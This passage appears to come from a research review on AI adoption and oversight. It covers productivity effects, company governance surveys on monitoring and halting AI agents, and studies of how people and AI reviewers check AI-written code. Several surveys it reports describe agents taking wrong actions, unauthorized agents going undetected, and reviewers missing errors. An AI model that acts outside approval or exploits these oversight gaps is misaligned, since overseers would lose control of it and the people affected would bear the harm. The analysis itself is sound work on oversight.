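Across the whole sample, plants with more structured monitoring and target-setting used slightly more AI, with one standard deviation more of these practices going with only 0.04 standard deviations more AI. Complements would show a positive correlation like this, and McElheran and colleagues treat it as a standard test for complementarity. But well-run plants may simply have more of both.

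This is consistent with the finding about old plants, because plants with good monitoring can be the most likely to adopt AI even if some adopters weaken the monitoring they have. If monitoring makes AI more valuable, those adopters weakened something that would have helped their investment pay off.

### Disruption as well as hidden investment

McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses at the plants they studied more to real disruption than to the uncounted investment of the J-curve model. In their instrument-method estimates, plants that used more AI built up more half-finished goods between stages of production, bought more robots and employed fewer people. The extra stocks suggest that work was no longer flowing smoothly, which costs money whether or not staff are also learning something useful.

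This qualifies the J-curve account but doesn't refute it. A plant may be building uncounted know-how while also losing output to the disruption. If old plants gave up routines that worked, some of the change was the opposite of investment, because it ran down an intangible asset that the accounts had never recorded. We can't tell from an early dip in output or a later recovery how much of the change was investment and how much was loss.

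### Organization capital in job descriptions

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, tried to observe this kind of know-how more directly by measuring it from descriptions of workers' jobs instead of inferring it from share prices. They studied organization capital, which they define as lasting, firm-specific knowledge that comes from experience and makes production more efficient.

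Their measure of AI investment is also based on people, using each firm's employment of workers with AI skills, from machine learning to generative AI and agents. Firms that invested more in AI had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. The gains came from AI-skilled jobs that build organization capital.

An insurer, for example, might employ one data scientist to run the same fraud model every week and another to work out how claims staff should use the model and what to do when it is wrong. The insurer learns more about its own operations from the second job, and by this account, companies benefit from AI through jobs of that kind.

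Babina and colleagues find that AI helps create organization capital, while the old factories seem to have lost some. The difference may come from the period or the kind of AI. Firms that employ AI specialists also have people who can rebuild routines around the new technology, but a struggling old plant may not. The absence of gains in the previous decade is at least consistent with manufacturers' losses at that time.

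The result is an association, and productive firms may find it easier to attract people with AI skills. Measuring AI through employees would also largely miss companies that rent AI agents and have no AI specialists. The main limitation for studying oversight is that organization capital includes much else, such as better sales methods. The approach is still useful because researchers could search the same job descriptions for oversight work.

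### What executives report

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) is based on nearly 750 responses from senior finance executives, collected between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through a quarterly survey by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. The median firm had 118 employees. More than half of the firms had already invested in AI, though the median firm planned to spend only $35,000 on it in 2026.

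The executives estimated that AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025, and expected 3.0 percent in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues also used the executives' reports of how AI had changed revenue and employment to calculate the change in revenue per employee. It was smaller, at about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

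Baslandze and colleagues think revenue gains are probably delayed, and that some improvements in quality don't yet show up in sales. British firms gave similar answers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Of those using AI, 56 percent reported higher productivity, but 77 percent had seen no change in revenue. This pattern could come from hidden investment or from executives overestimating what AI has done for them. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity from AI over the previous three years.

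Small firms in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues mostly paid for AI through subscriptions and other running costs. Their recorded assets would therefore leave out much of the know-how that goes with their AI, as with the insurer that rents its agents. An executive might know that the firm spent months teaching staff to catch AI errors, but the productivity questions would capture this effort only through its effect on revenue or headcount.

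Firms' reasons for not investing in AI bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety requirements slow its spread in high-stakes work. When Baslandze and colleagues asked for those reasons, 42 percent said the technology was too immature and 36 percent said their workers weren't trained to use it. Some firms therefore wait until their workers are trained, although learning to use AI isn't the same as learning to catch its mistakes.

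British firms seem less willing to wait. The most common challenges they named in using AI safely were data security and the accuracy of its output, which checking is meant to address. Yet most told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that such concerns had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. That may have been reasonable for firms that only wanted help drafting emails, but the survey doesn't show whether firms that gave AI more responsibility were more cautious.

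## What surveys of companies' AI governance show

Government statisticians ask little about oversight, but consultancies, auditors and software companies asked thousands of managers about it in 2026. They usually call it "AI governance", which covers a company's rules for approving, supervising and correcting its AI as well as its compliance with the law. Nearly all of them concluded that governance lags behind AI use. Their results on specific questions often differ widely, mostly because they asked different people or applied different standards.

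### Who answered, and who paid

ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, polled people in its own field for *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). They answered as individuals, so they might not have known things that their colleagues knew well. Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) surveyed people who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI at US companies with at least 500 employees, and many of them were in effect assessing their own work. The same is true of the AI decision-makers polled by EY (2026) and the governance and risk specialists in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026).

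Most respondents in Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) ran operations or finance. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an IBM-commissioned survey of executives in Europe and the Gulf. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne ran at companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

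| Survey | Respondents | Date | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals | Published May 2026 | Training and credentials, including one in AI audit |
| EY | 202 executives | Published September 2026 | Audits and consulting |
| Grant Thornton | 950 business leaders | February–March 2026 | Audits and advice |
| Schellman | 525 professionals | April–May 2026 | AI audits and certification |
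| IBM | 3,221 executives | September 2026 | AI technology and consulting |
| McKinsey | About 500 organizations | December 2025–January 2026 | Consulting |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers | Published November 2026 | Sponsor not named, but the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy, commented on the results |

Every named sponsor has something to sell to readers worried about AI oversight. A sponsor can benefit from that worry without inventing answers, because it can choose the questions and the headline. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud study finds governance maturity is strongest predictor* is unusually open in disclosing that Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

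The samples don't represent companies in general either. Grant Thornton surveyed 100 leaders in each of nine industries and 50 in banking, so private equity funds count for as much as all of manufacturing. Schellman did not weight its results.

### Policies on paper

Surveys differ widely on how many companies have a formal AI policy. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reported that 98 percent did. Schellman found a formal AI governance policy at 57 percent of companies. In ISACA's poll, 38 percent had a "formal, comprehensive" policy, 30 percent had a limited one and 25 percent had none.

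The word "comprehensive" explains part of the difference, since 68 percent of ISACA's respondents had a policy of some kind. Company size probably explains much of the rest, because EY polled only public companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, which have legal departments that write policies.

Having a policy also doesn't ensure that people follow it when they are in a hurry. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47 percent of EY's respondents knew their organization had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. Among those whose companies used AI agents, 49 percent said they had not adapted their governance framework to agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). In Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026), 28 percent of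 organizations with a formal policy on acceptable AI use still handled violations informally, case by case.

Boards seem quicker to approve AI than to say how managers should control it. In Grant Thornton's survey, 75 percent of boards had approved major AI investments and 52 percent had set expectations for governance. (The report describes the second group as "fewer than half", which contradicts its own figures.) In Schellman's survey, only 36 percent of boards regularly discussed the risks of AI bought from other companies. Our hypothetical insurer uses this kind of AI, and a policy limited to systems built in-house would not cover any of it.

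### Monitoring

According to Neely, 26 percent of the companies in EY's survey could not detect unauthorized AI agents on their systems. The true share may be higher, because a company that has overlooked an agent has no particular reason to doubt that it can detect them.

ISACA (2026) asked how people oversee what AI does, which comes closer to measuring the oversight companies achieve than their capacity for it. Only 36 percent of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect. Another 26 percent said people review selected decisions afterward, 11 percent said people step in only after an alert, and 20 percent didn't know. Reviewing selected decisions afterward can be sensible when actions are low-stakes and reversible. The 20 percent who didn't know are more worrying, because their job is to audit and secure such systems.

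More than half of Vanson Bourne's respondents said that their AI could either act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. These answers describe very different amounts of freedom, and even an ordinary spam filter fits the first. The combined figure therefore can't show how many companies let AI make serious decisions alone.

Surveys also conflict on how many organizations let agents make serious decisions. In early 2026, 5 percent of Grant Thornton's respondents let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, which EconoTimes reported in December, 41 percent let agents make or approve "material business decisions". Agents may have gained authority over those months, but the wording alone could explain most of the difference.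 Grant Thornton asked about decisions that nobody reviews, whereas an organization counted in EY's 41 percent could let an agent approve large purchases and still have a manager check them every evening.

In the December survey, only 6 percent of organizations had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities covering most or all of their agents. That figure excludes any company that lacks even one of the three. If 40 percent of companies had each capability, and having one made the others no more likely, only about 6 percent would have all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The other 94 percent therefore don't necessarily lack all three, and 52 percent of respondents said they had real-time oversight of most or all agents. The low figure is still informative, because detecting a problem is of limited use to a company that can't undo the damage.

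### Would they pass an audit?

Two surveys taken a few weeks apart seem to contradict each other. In Grant Thornton's, 78 percent of leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. In Schellman's, 74 percent of respondents thought they could pass an AI compliance audit today.

Grant Thornton's 78 percent and Schellman's 74 percent could both be true of the same people. If 22 of 100 executives were very confident of passing, 52 were fairly confident and 26 were doubtful, Grant Thornton would report the 78 who were less than very confident, and Schellman would report the 74 who expected to pass.

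The finding also became less accurate as it was repeated. Grant Thornton's press release for the survey, *A widening 'AI proof gap' is emerging* (2026), changed "strong confidence" to "full confidence". Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* then reported that nearly eight in ten executives say their company couldn't pass. In the example above, only 26 of the 100 executives doubted that their company could pass.

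The choice of respondents probably also affects the results. Schellman surveyed people who work on AI and its controls, and such people can be much more optimistic than others. In Grant Thornton's survey, 39 percent of chief information and technology officers said their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7 percent of chief operating officers. If views of audits differ by role in the same way, a survey with more technology staff would show more confidence even if the companies were identical.

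The deadlines make the puzzle slightly harder, since an audit should be easier to pass with 90 days to prepare than it would be today. Respondents may also have pictured different audits. A compliance audit might only check whether a company obeys the few AI laws that apply to it, while a governance audit might require the insurer to explain how an agent reached a particular decision, which its log doesn't record. Grant Thornton says in its press release that it used "audit" only in a conceptual sense.

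Neither survey shows how many companies would pass an audit. Schellman claims in its headline that only 27 percent of enterprises "actually are" ready, but this is the share of respondents who called their governance program fully mature. That is also an opinion, and a company can pass an audit with a program it still hopes to improve. Firms that sell audits and advice also benefit from either result, because they can argue that executives who lack confidence need help and that those who have it may be mistaken.

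The survey results are more consistent on maturity. CIO Dive reports that one in five companies in a Deloitte survey had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. McKinsey put about 30 percent of organizations at level three or higher on a four-level scale for strategy, governance and control of agents. Given these results and Schellman's 27 percent, it is fairly safe to say that most large companies regard their own AI governance as unfinished.

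Completed reviews are more informative than predictions about future ones. Neely reports that among organizations in EY's survey that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92 percent found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, companies may choose their riskiest systems for them, and some of the problems may have been trivial. Even so, the figure is probably a reason for managers to be less confident in systems that nobody has reviewed.

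### Stopping and explaining a failure

ISACA asked how quickly organizations could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Fifty-six percent of respondents didn't know, 32 percent said within an hour and 7 percent said it would take longer. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, by contrast, 65 percent of leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Of the ISACA respondents who gave a time, 82 percent said an hour or less. The results differ mainly in how many people admitted that they didn't know, and senior leaders may be less inclined to admit it than the specialists who would have to shut the AI down.

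ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) reports that, of 681 European respondents, 59 percent didn't know how quickly they could stop a system and 21 percent could do so within half an hour. It suggests that at most organizations a faulty system could therefore run for longer than that. But not knowing how long a shutdown would take doesn't mean it would be slow. The 59 percent figure does show poor preparation, because someone who has to look up the procedure during an incident loses time that a practiced colleague would not.

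Estimates of incident planning also differ depending on whether a survey counts companies that have a plan or only those that have tested it. In Schellman's survey, 44 percent of organizations had response procedures specifically for AI incidents. In Grant Thornton's, only 20 percent had tested a response plan for AI failures. Our insurer, with its two-page procedure and one engineer to call, would count as prepared in the first survey, but in the second only if someone had rehearsed the procedure.

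After stopping an AI system, a firm has to investigate what went wrong and learn from it. Only 43 percent of ISACA's respondents were fairly or completely confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. In IBM's survey, 80 percent of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40 percent of those executives said their organization had changed its AI governance policy in response. Nordqvist points out that the other organizations may have retrained staff or fixed the software instead.

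### Do companies with more AI have better oversight?

Confidence in passing an audit varies enormously with how far a company has got with AI. Among organizations still running pilots, 7 percent of Grant Thornton's respondents were very confident. Among those with fully integrated AI, 74 percent were. (It's a coincidence that this matches Schellman's figure.)

This could mean that companies catch up. A firm testing one chatbot has little reason to prepare for an audit and may sensibly build most of its controls as it expands. If so, the 78 percent who lack strong confidence include many companies that don't need it yet.

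It could also mean that weak governance keeps companies from moving beyond pilots, or that well-run companies do better at everything. It may partly reflect overconfidence, because the same executive answered both questions. An executive who is too quick to call the company's AI "fully integrated" may also overrate its controls.

Grant Thornton prefers the first explanation, writing that these are the same organizations at different stages of one journey. But it surveyed each organization only once, so it didn't observe any of them moving from one stage to the next. It also says that organizations with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass an audit, but its survey found only that they are ten times more likely to be very confident of passing.

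Other surveys find a similar pattern. In Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), 78 percent of organizations with mature governance had agents in production, compared with 22 percent of those still developing theirs. IBM (2026) found that organizations with built-in controls deploy 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance. Both present this as evidence that governance speeds up AI. But causation could easily run the other way, since a company with thousands of agents can't approve each action by hand and has to automate its controls.

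EY and Oxford Economics came closer to testing whether oversight complements AI. Of the organizations with full control of their agents, 54 percent would let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. Choi's model predicts roughly this result, because better controls make it less risky to give AI more authority. Among organizations that had seen an agent take a wrong action, 77 percent of those with full control had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62 percent of the others.

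These comparisons depend on few answers, since six percent of 1,754 is about 105 respondents and not all of them had seen an agent go wrong. The organizations may also differ in size, budget or general competence, so the results are only weak evidence that oversight complements AI.

### When governance gets in the way

Companies also say that oversight hinders AI projects. In a survey of 1,200 business decision-makers for OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96 percent said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports this alongside an IBM survey in which 77 percent of technology executives said that AI adoption was outpacing governance.

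The 96 percent figure is weak evidence of too much oversight, because a large company is likely to have at least one affected initiative even if problems are uncommon. If a company has 30 AI initiatives and each has an independent 10 percent chance of a delay, the chance that at least one is delayed is about 96 percent. "Complicated" also covers requirements as minor as filling in a form.

Some delay is also a sign of too little capacity. According to Grant Thornton, central review bodies become overwhelmed as companies find more uses for AI, and the queues slow the business without reducing risk. In its press release, the firm recommends setting the rules centrally but training reviewers in each division to apply them. Slow approval can also leave more AI without oversight. In OneTrust's survey, 33 percent of respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes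 weren't available quickly enough.

Of Vanson Bourne's 3,600 respondents, 87 percent said that AI initiatives needed faster authorization, and 91 percent of that group also wanted a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI. These answers are unsurprising, since few managers would ask for slower approval or worse control. The respondents' ranking of their priorities is more useful. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45 percent, and deploying AI as quickly as possible was for 26 percent.

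Some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that concern about safety holds companies back. Nearly two-thirds of McKinsey's respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling AI agents. But 77 percent of the technology executives IBM surveyed said that adoption had got ahead of governance, which suggests that such concern doesn't always slow companies enough for governance to keep up.

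These surveys don't show whether companies spend too little on AI governance. In Schellman's survey, 90 percent of companies had set aside money for it, but that could mean anything from paying a consultant to funding a new department.

The surveys suggest that know-how is harder to get than money. Nearly 60 percent of McKinsey's respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices. Training was also the most underfunded area of AI investment in Grant Thornton's survey, where 34 percent of finance leaders said it got too little. Much of this training is about using AI rather than checking it, but either skill takes longer to build than a dashboard takes to buy.

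### What changed from 2025 to 2026

Only repeated survey questions can show a lag, and a few sponsors asked the same ones two years in a row. The figures on AI use come from a larger McKinsey survey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The figures on unapproved AI come from Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
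|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations using AI that are scaling it across the enterprise | 38 percent | 44 percent | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Large organizations scaling AI agents | 27 percent | 40 percent | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Organizations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy | 28 percent | 38 percent | ISACA |
| Organizations that train all employees on AI | 22 percent | 33 percent | ISACA |
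| Average maturity of responsible AI practices | 2.0 | 2.3 | McKinsey |
| Organizations that don't know whether staff use unapproved generative AI | 6.3 percent | 17.6 percent | Osterman Research |

Policies and training spread about as fast as AI agents did at large organizations. When ISACA released its European results, its chief global strategy officer said the gap between deployment and governance was growing, but the answers to questions ISACA has asked more than once don't establish that.

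The surveys also don't refute the claim that oversight lags behind use, because they count a company and its policy once each year, even if the company has gone from ten agents to ten thousand under the same policy.

ISACA's figures give some evidence that AI use came before the rules in some organizations. In its 2026 poll, 90 percent believed that employees were using AI in their organization, while 25 percent had no active policy. Even if all of the other 10 percent lacked a policy, at least 15 percent of organizations had employees using AI without one. Since the share with a formal policy is rising, some organizations are evidently writing one after their employees have started using AI, which is a lag in written policies at least.

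McKinsey's maturity score is harder to interpret because the survey changed between rounds. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier round, which surveyed more than 750 leaders on four areas of practice. The later round had about 500 respondents and added a fifth area, control of AI agents. Companies scored poorly on agents, so adding this area may have hidden some improvement. But in the earlier round, US respondents averaged 2.4 and Indian respondents 2.5, compared with 2.0 overall. These differences are larger than the 0.3-point rise between rounds, so a change in who answered could have produced the rise.

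McKinsey also found that confidence in companies' responses to AI incidents had fallen, with almost 60 percent of those affected calling the response satisfactory or worse. But only about 8 percent of organizations reported an incident, so this finding is based on roughly 40 answers. McKinsey also treats "satisfactory" as an unfavorable rating.

Osterman Research's survey, commissioned by the governance software company AvePoint, points most clearly to a widening gap. The share of organizations that couldn't say whether staff used unapproved AI nearly tripled from 2025 to 2026. For unapproved agents, the share was 21.1 percent in 2026. The increase might also mean that managers have become more realistic. Someone who answered "no" in 2025 and "I don't know" in 2026 may have realized that they had never been able to see what employees do.

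Following the same companies would help separate these possibilities. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 552 respondents who took part in both years gave answers that matched those of the full sample, so the rise in AI use is unlikely to have come merely from a change in who responded. None of the governance surveys reports a similar check, so the evidence that AI use is growing is better than the evidence on whether oversight is keeping up.

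## Whether review keeps up with AI-produced work

Surveys can show what managers believe about oversight, but not how much checking their staff do. Software development provides better evidence, because programmers' tools record nearly every change to the code, who checked it and how long the check took.

### How a code change gets checked

A programmer usually edits a separate copy of a program, then opens a "pull request" to show colleagues the changed lines and ask them to accept the change. Automatic tests run, and a reviewer reads the lines and then comments, asks for corrections or approves. Someone then merges the change into the shared version. If it causes trouble, the team can fix it with another pull request or undo it with a "revert".

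An AI agent can now write a change, review it, or do both. Many projects also let people merge changes without any review.

### A company that tripled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

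Output per developer doubled in ten months. By then AI wrote about 90 percent of the changes, and the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61. But the number of people reviewing changes had grown only 1.5-fold.

Combining the study's figures gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 changes before the surge, and to the 310 that took their place:

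| What people did with the change | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | about 145 |
| Didn't review it | 11 | about 100 |

The number of reviews with a comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. This is consistent with each reviewer having a fixed amount of attention, although a reviewer can also read a change closely and find nothing to say.

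AI reviewers filled much of the gap. They covered about 19 percent of changes at first and 84 percent by the end.

After the first human review, AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to complete the process than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, 90 percent of changes that received a written comment completed the whole process within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

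He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, although the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold because developers were producing so much more. Developers opened more bug fixes after merging AI-written changes than after merging others, but new features increased by about as much, so developers were probably just busier. The records leave out service failures, and bug-fix counts miss flaws that nobody has noticed.

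This is more direct evidence of a lag than any survey provides, because it tracks AI use and human review in the same company over time. The number of reviewers grew by half while the work tripled. It's less clear that the oversight gap grew, since that depends on how good the AI reviewers were and how often AI-written code was wrong. The company may also have been right not to add more reviewers, since having fewer of them for each piece of work has not visibly harmed it so far. It was also unusual in having many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its output probably grew more than most companies' did.

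### Mixed results from public projects

Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from the public records of open-source projects on GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. About 61 percent had no recorded review and another 23 percent had only AI reviewers, so 84 percent had no visible human review.

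Some projects hardly review any pull requests, whether AI agents or people write them. In projects that had both kinds, 70 percent of agents' pull requests had no visible human review, compared with 69 percent of people's. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a developer who asks an agent for a change may read the result and merge it without commenting.

People did review the agents' work differently. In the same projects, about a quarter of their comments on it were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on changes written by people.

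Human review of agents' work may have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen toward 14 percent, about the same as for human-written changes. However, in 40 percent of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' work gets more review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

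Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over seven months. From the first half of their reviews to the second, the share that approved the pull request rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share that requested changes fell by half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

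Over the same months, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But agents were improving, and reviewers could reasonably approve better code with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out this explanation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same rise in approvals but uses the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support. It also reports that the median comment was only 11 words long, which makes comments a crude measure of attention.

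Agarwal and colleagues see their result as the opposite of Yu and colleagues'. Both could be right, since one measures whether a human reviewed a change and the other measures how thorough the review was. Humans may be reviewing more of the agents' changes but reviewing each one less thoroughly.

There is also some evidence that AI-written changes need more oversight than human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. But He and colleagues found no such difference at their company.

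*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 3.68 percent of merged changes written by agents needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34 percent of those written by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About 70 percent of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that had written the change.

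These data end in mid-2025, and newer agents may make fewer mistakes. But the data show how the need for oversight can grow faster than output. If a team tripled its output and its rate of faulty changes rose from 2.34 to 3.68 percent, it would have almost five times as many faulty changes to find.

### Is this the bottom of a J-curve?

In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) reviews 67 sources and concludes that software development is at the bottom of a productivity J-curve. Farrag argues that companies have adopted AI tools but lag in making the investments that should go with them, including verification practices, governance and precise specifications (written statements of what a program must do).

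The main evidence is that individual programmers often speed up while their organizations don't. In data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, teams with high AI use merged 98 percent more pull requests, but reviews took 91 percent longer. Measures of how fast and reliably the organizations delivered software didn't improve. Farrag also cites a randomized trial by the research organization METR, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025.

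In the J-curve of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, firms are already making these investments during the dip, but Farrag argues that they haven't made them yet. A firm that skips this work builds no hidden asset to offset its slow progress, so the loss is real. Hidden investment should eventually produce returns, while a firm that never invests could remain in the dip.

It's also hard to identify a low point without following the same firms until they recover. Farrag combines studies of different programmers, tools and years, so a difference between two studies may not reflect a change over time.

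He and colleagues did follow one company, where output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The gradual growth fits with people building up know-how, but there was no initial loss.

Delays at the company did look like a J-curve. The 90th-percentile delay across all changes rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. It fell because more changes skipped careful human review, and the changes that still got it remained slower than before the surge. If AI reviewers catch as much as people did, the company made the investment that Farrag says is missing. Otherwise, it regained its speed by giving up oversight, and some of the resulting problems may come later. We would need to know how many mistakes people and AI reviewers catch to tell which happened.

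### How well people check AI's work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks with a visible error in two, and passed the checks despite containing a mistake in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

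Participants found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. Advanced programmers did so in 57 percent of cases and beginners in 17 percent. People who often used AI agents did no better than others. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the mistake, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly.

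A visible error made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible error, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the exact rate is unreliable. Still, reviewers may well do worse at work, where most see long runs of correct output, than in this experiment, where the agent got four of six tasks wrong.

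Participants improved from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but the result suggests that a firm can make its reviewers better by telling them what they missed. A count of reviewers would not capture this investment in know-how.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a test in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. Students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. When only one cell in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones.

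Taking a majority vote among students made this worse, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones. If each person is more likely than not to miss something, a majority is even more likely to miss it. Suppose three people each have an independent 49 percent chance of spotting a bad cell. A majority will spot it about 48.5 percent of the time. If it were enough for one person to flag the cell, the group would catch it about 87 percent of the time, but would also raise more false alarms. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the rarity of bad cells biases everyone toward missing them.

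A follow-up with 290 users of a medical labeling app found some remedies. A fifth of the cells were cancerous, and the app gave users feedback by mixing in extra pictures with known answers. Users missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback pictures showed cancer. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then correcting the group's average for its known bias, cut the group's misses from about 28 percent to about 9 percent. These users were judging cells rather than an AI's work, but a company could try something similar by slipping known errors into its reviewers' queue.

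None of these experiments varied reviewers' workload. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because fixing a mistake also takes time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) controlled the effort of an AI reviewer by limiting how many lines it could look up in each draft. The reviewer caught 32 percent of planted errors with one look-up, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. By these figures, a reviewer with nine look-ups for nine drafts containing one error each would find about three errors by checking one line in every draft, but only one by using all nine look-ups on a single draft. If people work similarly, reviewing everything briefly can be a sensible response to overload, even though most errors get through.

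In the earlier example without screening software, the hypothetical insurer's ten reviewers caught all 50 errors a week in the claims they read. If they catch only 40 percent, roughly the rate in the programming experiment, they find 20. An eleventh reviewer would then find two more errors a week, which would save $800 but cost $1,500. Teaching the ten existing reviewers to catch 80 percent would save $8,000 a week. The insurer could therefore have enough reviewers but invest too little in their skill.

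### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers are getting better quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to public projects in which people had later confirmed a bug. The best AI reviewer named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, compared with 47.7 percent for a model released about five months earlier. It also found 64 percent of the bugs that the original review had missed and people had discovered only after merging the change.

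Performance dropped by as much as 25.5 percent on 800 changes to one large company's private code. More of those bugs could not be recognized without knowing the rest of the project. The test also measured only how many known bugs the AI found, not how many false alarms it raised, and false alarms take up reviewers' time.

Catalini and colleagues warn that one AI may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a different field. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the errors they missed by deleting information from a paper rather than adding something false. Even a company that ran every available checker could therefore overlook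 missing information.

AI reviewers also struggle with rules that aren't written in the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI found all five textbook programming errors in one set. The five errors in another set broke conventions of particular fields, such as how to divide an insurance premium over part of a year. AI reviewers caught between none and all of these, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Five errors are far too few for a reliable rate, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar result. Agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

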